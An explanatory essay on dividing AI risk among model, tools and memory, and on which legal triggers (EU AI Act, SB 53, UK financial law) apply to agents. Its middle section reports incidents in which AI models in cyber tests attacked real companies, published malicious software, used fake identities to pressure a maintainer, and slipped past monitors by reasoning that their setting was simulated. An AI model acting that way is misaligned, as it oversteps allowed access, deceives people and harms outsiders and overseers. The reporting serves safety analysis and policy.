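A designer can make a factory arm safer by reducing its force, but a weapon needs enough force to destroy its target, so its safety depends on control over when, where and against whom it acts. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in its *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) that states limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which forces may use such weapons. Most of these limits apply to the operation rather than to any part of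 the weapon, so an inspector could not check them by examining the weapon in storage.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. They have long disagreed over whether international rules should be legally binding. The United States and Russia are among those that have resisted binding ones.

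## Dividing risk and blame among the parts

When an AI system causes harm, the companies that supplied its parts may disagree about how much of the risk came from each part. Regulators face a similar question when deciding where a rule would do the most good. Reasonable methods of calculating each part's share give different answers, and even a fair division may not show which part to control.

Suppose an evaluator tests the household assistant with every combination of model, payment tool and memory, and counts serious errors per 1,000 tasks. The figures are invented.

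| Parts present | Serious errors per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Model | 1 |
| Tool | 0 |
| Memory | 0 |
| Model and tool | 6 |
| Model and memory | 2 |
| Tool and memory | 0 |
| All three | 12 |

The tool and the memory cause no errors without a model because nothing uses them. The model alone makes one error, perhaps by giving the family the wrong deadline for a tax payment. With the tool, it can also pay the wrong account. With both the tool and the memory, it can also save the wrong account number and pay that account again next month.

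### Testing parts alone and removing them one by one

Separate tests of the three parts find one error in one part and none in the other two, while the complete assistant makes 12 errors. An inspector who approved the assistant based on the separate tests would miss 11 of the 12.

The opposite method, called leave-one-out, starts with the complete assistant and removes one part at a time. Removing the model cuts errors from 12 to 0, so the model scores 12. Removing the tool cuts them to 2, so the tool scores 10, and removing the memory cuts them to 6, so the memory scores 6. The scores add up to 28, more than twice the number of errors, because an error that needs all three parts counts against each of them.

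Each score still correctly estimates what would happen if someone removed that part and nothing else. A family deciding whether to switch off the memory should use its score of 6. The scores are misleading only when someone treats them as shares. If each error cost €100 and every supplier paid according to its score, the suppliers would pay €2,800 for €1,200 of harm.

### Shapley shares

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing what a group produces among its members. The same method can divide the assistant's errors among its parts. A part's Shapley share is the number of errors it adds when the parts are put together one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

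| Order of assembly | Model adds | Tool adds | Memory adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, tool, memory | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Model, memory, tool | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Tool, model, memory | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Tool, memory, model | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory, model, tool | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Memory, tool, model | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 34/6 ≈ 5.67 | 25/6 ≈ 4.17 | 13/6 ≈ 2.17 |

Every row adds up to 12, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. For any number of parts n, the share of part i is

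φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S + i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S of the other parts, s is the number of parts in the group, and v is the number of errors. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S go in before part i.

Shapley proved that no other method meets all four of these conditions. The shares add up to the total, parts that always add the same amount get equal shares, and a part that never adds anything gets zero. If an evaluator counts two kinds of error separately, each part's shares for the two kinds also add up to its share for both together. The division is fair in this sense, but it doesn't account for who was careless, who could have foreseen the errors or who earned money from the product, all of which may matter to a court.

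The same figures also show how many errors come from each combination. To find the three-way interaction, the evaluator takes the total, subtracts the result for each pair and adds back the result for each single part:

12 − 6 − 2 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5.

These five errors occur only when all three parts are present. Of the other seven, the model alone causes one, the model and tool together cause five, and the model and memory together cause one. Shapley's method splits each of these amounts equally among the parts involved, so the tool gets half of the five errors it causes with the model and a third of the five that require all three parts, which again comes to 4.17. The breakdown is often more useful to a regulator than the shares, because it shows that any test without the tool would miss 10 of the 12 errors.

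Few evaluators could fill in such a table for a real product. Three parts have eight possible combinations, counting the empty one, but ten parts have 1,024, and each combination needs a controlled comparison like those described earlier. Serious errors are also rare. An evaluator would need about 23,000 tasks per combination to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one error per 1,000 tasks from two, at the usual 5% significance level.

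### A second payment tool

Now suppose the family installs a second payment tool identical to the first, and the assistant still makes 12 serious errors per 1,000 tasks. Removing just one tool doesn't reduce the errors, because the assistant uses the other one. Leave-one-out therefore gives each tool a score of zero, although removing both would cut the errors from 12 to 2.

Shapley's method gives each tool 1.25, which is better than zero but still odd. The two tools together have a share of 2.5, down from 4.17 for the single tool. The model's share has risen to 6.92 and the memory's to 2.58, although neither component has changed. A toolmaker could therefore reduce its share of the blame by supplying the same tool twice under different names.

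An evaluator can deal with this by simultaneously removing all the parts that do the same job. But substitutes such as the browser and the document editor are easy to overlook.

Safeguards can also substitute for each other. If a spending limit and a list of approved payees would each stop a false payment, removing them one at a time in a test will make both look useless. If both are missing when the family loses money, a critic can blame the whole loss on either omission.

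### Why the largest share may be the wrong place to act

The model has the largest share in the original example, but that doesn't make it the best part to change. Suppose retraining the model would cost €500,000 and cut errors from 12 to 6, while adding a list of approved payees to the payment tool would cost €2,000 and cut them to 3. Shapley shares measure the effect of having a part or not having it, whereas most controls keep the part and change how it works.

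The benefits of controls also can't simply be added together. If retraining halves the remaining errors, it prevents six errors when used alone but only 1.5 once the payee list is in place.

The shares also change with the setting. Suppose the assistant moves to a small office that deals only with known suppliers. The model alone still makes one error per 1,000 tasks and the model with memory still makes two, but the model with the tool makes only three, and all three parts together make four. The three-way interaction is now zero, and the memory's share falls from 2.17 to 0.5, although its software is the same. A share calculated in one setting therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of the component.

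Even in one setting, a part's marginal risk depends on what would replace it. Removing the model prevents all 12 errors per 1,000 tasks, but if the realistic alternative is another model that makes nine in the same system, the original model's marginal risk is only three.

### The Claude incidents

All these problems arose in 2026, when Anthropic tried to explain why several of its Claude models had entered real computer systems during safety tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides a piece of information in a simulated network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that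 built the exercises, had left a connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application. A wider search later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure their full capability.

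In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company also told Congress in writing that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a claim it later walked back. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed an operational security failure and two problems with the models' behaviour.

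In its full assessment in September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had acted in ways their developer did not want. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5.

The July and September diagnoses can both be partly right. In September Anthropic still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been sealed off from the internet, so the open connection was necessary. But that doesn't show that the model behaved acceptably once connected. In July Anthropic had relied on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as a simulation, and it later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

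In a later experiment, Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action separately and asked whether they came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such signs at only 1% of its actions. Some of the gap may be because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question unprompted. The rest must come from the long record of earlier steps in the original model's input, since the weights were the same. The effects of the model and the context are therefore hard to separate even in a single run.

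### Changing one factor at a time

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents by stopping the record of a run at a chosen point, changing some of the text or substituting another model, and letting the run continue. These replays and the tests of the missing safeguards give something like leave-one-out results for the Mythos 5 incident.

| Single change | Result |
|---|---|
| Close the internet connection | Anthropic believes the incident would not have happened |
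| Switch on the cyberattack filters from a public model | The filters would have ended the run |
| State outright that the server is live on the public internet | No replay uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Repeat the limits of the exercise just before the next action | 90% of replays stopped |
| Replace Mythos 5 with Claude Opus 5 | No replay went ahead at the next step |

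Each change appears to remove most or all of the danger, so anyone could pick one change and call its absence the cause. Like the scores that added up to 28, these results don't show each factor's share of the danger. Five factors have 32 possible combinations, but the table covers only the original conditions and five single changes. The rows also measure different outcomes from different points in the run.

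The second row shows a control that is effective but unsuitable. The filters react within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack exercise. They would have prevented the harm by stopping the test, whereas closing the connection would have let most of the exercise continue. US Representative Casar (2026) also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its claims about safeguards while it withheld the logs. A week later Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 run, though not the others.

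A safeguard's effectiveness depends on the model it guards. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Another monitor, which reads records after a run, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic hid Mythos 5's reasoning from that monitor, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning had led the monitor to the same conclusion. An evaluator who tested the monitor with a different model would therefore have overestimated its value.

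The reminder in the fourth row also lost much of its effect as the model kept working. When the model took three turns between the reminder and the replayed step, it stopped in only 40% of replays. A supplier could truthfully report that the reminder works 90% of the time, but a deployer who gave it once at the start of a long task might get very little protection.

### How the models responded to signs of a real target

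The July report compared the three models it had identified. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but returned to the idea that it was in a simulation. The internal research model, the newest, stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

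The warning was justified. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run from the point where it had stopped, for up to ten actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 90% chance of stopping within about 400 actions. But the reasoning that led the model to continue may well recur, in which case it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

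The replays also showed that the models responded to different information. Opus 4.7 responded mainly to whether it had permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays and in 67% of those where Anthropic added evidence that the company was real. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

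In replays with Mythos 5, Anthropic added strong but inconclusive evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The model's reasoning then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. A test that measured only whether the model could recognise a real system would have missed this failure, which was in what the model did next.

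The lack of a working exit can also contribute, as it did with the early Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic later gave the internal research model a working exit with no penalty for using it. In replays starting just after that model's own target had shut down, it always took the exit within four turns. In replays starting later, when it was considering whether the internet was real, it left 40% of the time.

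Replays with other models give better evidence about the model's contribution, because each model starts from the same record. The table shows how often each model did not take the next harmful step. The figures are approximate and were read from Anthropic's charts.

| Incident replayed | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
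| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did consistently well. Opus 5 went from perfect in one situation to near zero in another, so the effect on risk of replacing a model with Opus 5 depends on the situation. These replays covered only one turn, and the new model started from a history of actions that another model had chosen. Opus 5 might never have reached the same point on its own, or it might have reached a worse one.

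Anthropic therefore also ran complete simulated exercises with no proper solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of these runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 27% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In other tests, where models could finish a task only by probing or breaking out of a sealed environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out 70% of the time, compared with 59% for Mythos 5. A ranking of models by their contribution to risk would therefore depend on the task, even among tasks designed to provoke similar behaviour. The rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because the automated tester was trying to provoke harm.

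Some of the model's contribution also came from decisions about its training. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the version without the exercises because employees found it more usable, but now considers removing them a mistake. When it resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of such exercises, the resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is evidence that retraining could reduce the risk, but the score came from 12 simulated situations, so it doesn't show whether the retrained model would have left the real systems alone.

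### The UK case

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in late July, but according to its *Incident Report*, it had deliberately connected the models to the internet to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. As in Anthropic's tests, the developers' cyberattack filters were off.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

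| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The UK case involved no accidental connection. This seriously weakens the view that the misconfiguration explains Anthropic's incidents, at least for Mythos 5, which behaved badly with and without such a connection. But the UK case doesn't show that the model alone was enough to cause the harm, because it still needed internet access and the exercise was flawed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with those instructions. In other runs, however, an agent went beyond the exercise even though AISI had given it what it needed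 to solve the task properly.

The difference between 21% and 3% suggests that the model mattered, but the nine runs are not independent evidence. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, including instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. One early decision could therefore have raised the count for several runs. The totals also don't show whether the models received the faulty instructions equally often.

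Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The history and available tools were the same, so the choice of model made a large difference at that point. But closing the connection would have prevented the whole incident, so the 83% figure isn't the model's share of responsibility for it.

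Warning the model was much more effective before the attack began than after. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to say that it could harm real people, the rate at which the model started the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped voluntarily in 2% of replays, or 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

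AISI got a less encouraging result. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how AISI researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall. The two results may be compatible, since AISI's summary showed a course of action already begun, while Anthropic's successful warning came before the attack. Before relying on a warning, a regulator would need to know how far into a task the model would be when it received one.

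Both organisations found something wrong with the model, but the first remedy can be to secure the test environment rather than improve the model. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute is introducing tighter network controls and live monitoring, which can protect outsiders even from models nobody has tested yet.

Newer models behaved much better in both organisations' follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that the organisations disagree about why. Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. In Anthropic's own simulations, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after concluding that their surroundings were fake. Recognising a test could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous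 than it would be in a real system.

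## Choosing what a law applies to

A law needs a trigger, a fact that brings a model, product, company or activity within its scope, even if regulators write it before anyone agrees on how much each part contributes to the risk. The EU's AI Act has two triggers, the computation used to train a model and the purpose for which a provider supplies a system. In California and New York, the trigger depends mainly on the developer, and in UK financial law it depends on what a business does for its customers. Under each trigger, only some changes in the household assistant would affect whether the law applies.

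### Models: computation used in training

The AI Act has one set of duties for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that lawmakers designed the act around systems with particular uses and added the duties for general-purpose models late in the negotiations.

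Providers of general-purpose models must document them, with an exception for some open-source models. If a model also poses "systemic risk", its provider must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The act puts a model in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and the resulting risks could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights and spread through products built on the model.

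Article 51(2) presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, using the rule of thumb

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Two trillion more tokens would put it over.

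It is therefore easy to tell early on whether a model meets the threshold, but the threshold doesn't reflect anything that happens after training. Running the same model takes about 2N operations per token, so an attempt at a task that uses 50 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ operations. That is a millionth of the threshold, and these operations don't count towards it under the act. Yet in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a token budget of that size greatly increased the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete.

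Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make a similar criticism of SB 1047, a California bill with a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the governor vetoed in 2024. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models, but it has the same weakness.

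People can also disagree about how to count training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed training runs, or the computation that another model used to generate training data. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the count. But a developer near the threshold still has a reason to choose a counting method that keeps it below, and a regulator who suspects this has to audit the training records.

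A law could avoid the proxy by applying only when a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities or disclose them. It would also require agreement on which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, which regulation is partly meant to find out. One advantage of a crude numerical threshold is that developers can't stay below it by skipping tests.

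### How tools enter the EU's rules on models

A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data and how many businesses use it. Point (e) covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, its level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". According to the Commission, autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation.

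So a component such as a tool can help bring a model under the stricter rules, even though the rules then apply to the model's provider. This makes it harder to avoid regulation by training a model with just under 10²⁵ operations. But access to tools is a difficult criterion to apply to a model on its own, since a model that can call tools can use almost anything a customer connects. If "access" covers all of those tools, the criterion would barely distinguish between most current models. It is more useful when the provider supplies the tools, for example by selling the model with a browser and control of a computer.

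The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives providers a detailed way to meet their duties. It is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers of models with systemic risk who sign it agree to always assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks.

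The Code lists a model's capabilities and propensities as sources of risk, along with factors outside its weights: access to tools, computing power and physical systems; the level of human oversight; and interactions with other AI systems. A developer therefore can't complete the assessment by looking only at a model's chat responses, and the Code's testing duties reflect this.

The Code also treats versions of a model with access to different tools as one model. A provider therefore cannot claim that the version with a browser is a separate model that needs no systemic-risk assessment because its training took no extra computation. The drawback is that one assessment may have to cover a chat product, a coding agent and a robot controller, which have little in common except their weights.

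A model's developer can also predict only so much. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some risks arise only once the model is put into a particular agent, with particular tools and surroundings. The developer can test a model with a bank connection, but it won't know that this family's mailbox contains a false note about the landlord's account. Listing tools as a source of risk makes the developer consider such situations in general, but someone closer to the family has to consider the actual one.

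### Systems: the provider's intended purpose

The AI Act's most demanding rules for systems apply only to those it classifies as high-risk. A system can qualify because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as some machinery, or a safety component of such a product. It can also qualify because its provider intends it for use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment and the administration of justice.

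The second route classifies a system by its area of use, so the system's tools and permissions have little effect on whether it is high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants for a manager can be high-risk even if it has no tools and takes no action. There is good reason to include it, since a biased ranking can harm people without any action by the system. The household assistant, with its access to the mailbox, bank account and browser, may not be high-risk, because paying a family's bills is not one of the eight areas.

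Intended purpose is also hard to use as a test for a product that will attempt any task. If a provider could avoid the rules by describing its agent as a "personal productivity assistant", the classification would depend on marketing. Gardhouse and colleagues say it was unsettled whether authorities could look beyond the stated purpose to how people use an agent.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would close much of this gap. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

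Under this approach, a company that advertises the household assistant as able to do "anything you can do on a computer" could not avoid the high-risk rules just by forbidding its use in recruitment in its terms of service. A company that consistently sold it for managing household bills probably could, even if both products used the same model and tools. The distinction is reasonable if customers follow the instructions, but if they don't, the narrower product may do the same work under lighter rules, at least until someone who changes its purpose takes on the provider's duties.

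None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some other rules apply to agents whatever their risk class. The act prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and its transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people or generate content since August 2026.

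Checking intended purpose takes more work than checking a computing threshold, because officials have to read each product's documents and decide which uses are foreseeable. The act gives individuals no right to sue under it, so enforcement depends almost entirely on the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, in six units whose work included promoting AI as well as regulating it. METR, which concentrates on testing agents built on the most advanced models, had about 30 staff. A developer can also change an agent's description much faster than an authority can investigate it.

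### Developers: the organisation behind the model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts its heaviest duties on large developers. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

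New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also focuses on large developers. It requires them to publish safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California's normal deadline is 15 days.

SB 53 regulates both companies and models, though people often describe these laws as regulating companies instead of models. A company with billions in revenue is outside the law if all its models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the law has some of the weaknesses of a computing threshold. Once a company has trained a model above that threshold, however, the law can cover the company's security and decision-making as well as the model.

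Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on spending rather than on the properties of a model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount as an illustration and expect the regime to cover only a handful of companies.

A main argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. One might be a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons, while the other is weaker but has that knowledge. A rule based on the properties of each model could miss this combination, but a duty on the company to manage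 all its risks would cover it.

Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. A rule that requires a report with each new model must define whether an old model with a new scaffold qualifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require reports at regular intervals, plus a report on any major decision likely to add substantial capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. They explicitly include decisions to integrate an existing model into a new system. This is one of the few proposals under which attaching a tool could trigger a duty without any change to the model or its stated purpose.

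A spending trigger is relatively easy to apply because companies already keep accounts and there are few companies to watch. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that such an attempt would be obvious in so small an industry. SB 53 partly deals with the problem by counting affiliates' revenue.

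The more serious objection is that a small firm can assemble a dangerous system from existing parts. Five people could rent access to a powerful model, connect it to customers' mailboxes and bank accounts, and sell the result without training anything. They would be far below both SB 53's thresholds and the $1 billion limit. Gardhouse and colleagues raise this objection, and think the California and New York laws may not address highly capable agents from smaller organisations.

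Supporters of developer rules can reply that the firm's model still comes from a large developer, whose safety duties cover it. If the developer hosts the model, it can also watch for abuse and close the firm's account. This reply works fairly well for misuse that shows up in the model's inputs and outputs. It works less well for the household assistant, because paying a forged invoice may look to the developer like paying a real one. It fails for an open-weight model that the firm runs itself.

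Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the related problem of dangerous abilities spreading to models well behind the frontier. They argue that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, because those companies would keep creating new kinds of risk, but they say they have no very good answer for the remaining systems. They recommend heavy investment in defending critical infrastructure, which would help against cyberattacks but not against a badly built agent that a customer has already given a bank password.

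Three proposals in the US Congress also focus on the most advanced models and their developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of early December 2026.

| Proposal | What its distinctive provisions attach to |
|---|---|
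| FRONTIER Act | Advanced models, through evaluations and a power to block dangerous ones, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The release of an advanced model, which would require approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer, which would have government evaluators on site and be liable for its models' unintended actions against third parties |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into deployment. If a customer connected a model to the wrong server and the model deleted an outsider's data, the developer might still have to pay. This would give developers a reason to control which tools their customers attach, though customers may be better placed to prevent such accidents.

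### Activities: what a business does for its customers

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out expectations for financial agents and tells technology companies and social media platforms to assess what their agents actually do. Calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it from needing authorisation. According to the payments news site The Paypers, the activities that may require authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, financial advice, credit broking and authorised information services.

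This position applies existing law. Section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (*The general prohibition*) forbids anyone to "carry on a regulated activity" in the UK unless they are authorised or exempt. The section doesn't mention software, so the same test applies whether a person, a simple script or an agent does the work. The FCA's *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities* explains that the ban applies to people acting by way of business and that breaking it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Payment services have separate licensing rules.

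In *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, Stan (2026) draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. This is a useful first approximation, and the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. But its list also includes advice and some information services. The law could therefore apply to the household assistant before it makes any payment, when a company offers to read the family's bank account or recommend what to do with their savings.

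The launch of Meta's Muse agent shows the effect on a real product. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the US version can read users' bank balances, investments and mortgage details to give personal guidance. Meta launched the UK version without this access, and says it will connect Muse to UK banking services only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any necessary licences. The prospect of regulation thus kept a component out of the UK version, even though no rule addressed that component.

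The UK version of Muse can still spend users' money, by making online purchases and renewing car insurance, but it can't read their bank statements. Someone grading tools by their potential for harm might have let it read the statements but not spend the money. Existing financial law developed around particular services, and its boundaries don't always match the hazards an agent poses.

The test also leaves out tools that give only general information. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that such tools fall outside financial regulation, and that the boundary may eventually need to move. A chatbot might therefore need a licence to give a single family a personal recommendation, but not to give a million people the same bad generalisation about pensions. The family is probably also outside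 the rules if they connect free software to their own account, since they aren't acting by way of business, though their bank still has its own duties.

Companies can avoid the test by removing the regulated function, as Meta did, but can't easily avoid it by changing a product's name or technical design. Removing the function is often what the regulator wants. A product can also come under the rules later. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes how an app that starts by presenting financial information may need authorisation once it gains new functions. The company has to reconsider its legal position whenever it adds a tool, and the FCA has to notice if it doesn't. The FCA says it will assess how the services develop over time, in guidance quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

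That means applying the activity test takes a lot of resources, although the FCA already has supervisors, powers and a register of firms. The test also places heavy demands on firms. A bank that rents an agent remains fully responsible for it and must show that it understands the agent's autonomy and risks. The bank also has to decide whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent, and how to check what the customer has allowed. Some of the information the bank needs may be available only to the company that trained the model.

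Rules on use can cover much more than the dangers that prompted them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions about people. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a small business might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decided who saw the ad. UK financial law has less of this problem because it lists the regulated activities, but no list will include every harmful thing a general agent can do.

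Other regulators cover some of what financial law omits. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, October 2026), a joint statement by the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, explains how existing laws apply to personal agents. For instance, data protection law can apply once a company stores notes from the family's mail, long before its agent pays a bill.

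### The household assistant under four triggers

The table applies the laws' main triggers to five changes. It leaves out data protection and other general laws.

| Change | EU computing threshold | EU intended purpose | California's SB 53 | UK financial activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a new model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Systemic-risk duties presumed to apply | No effect | Below the threshold | No effect |
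| A provider allows 20 times more tokens per task | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A provider adds a tool that reads bank accounts | No effect on the count, but may support designation | No effect by itself | No effect | May require authorisation |
| A provider starts selling the assistant to rank job applicants | No effect | High-risk duties from December 2027 | No effect | No effect |
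| A family connects a lock it bought separately | No effect | Probably no effect | No effect | No effect |

The second row is the most worrying for a regulator who relies on thresholds, because more tokens can greatly increase what a system can do. A company that already has safety duties may have to consider the change in its risk assessment, but the change alone doesn't bring a new company under any of these laws. In the last row, the provider may know nothing about the lock, and the family isn't developing a frontier model or running a financial business.

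### The case against rules centred on technical artifacts

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act wrongly locates risk in the technical artifacts it regulates, meaning models and systems that officials can identify and classify before they reach the market. But the risk from an agent depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions. Changes to these can increase the risk without affecting the training computation or the stated purpose, and so without changing the legal duties.

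They also point out that the makers of many important tools are neither model providers nor system providers under the act. A company that supplies only the payment tool may therefore have few duties under it, though its customers can require more by contract. They propose writing rules that take account of an agent's tools, permissions and interfaces, and making more use of the laws that already govern its surroundings, such as contract, tort and financial regulation.

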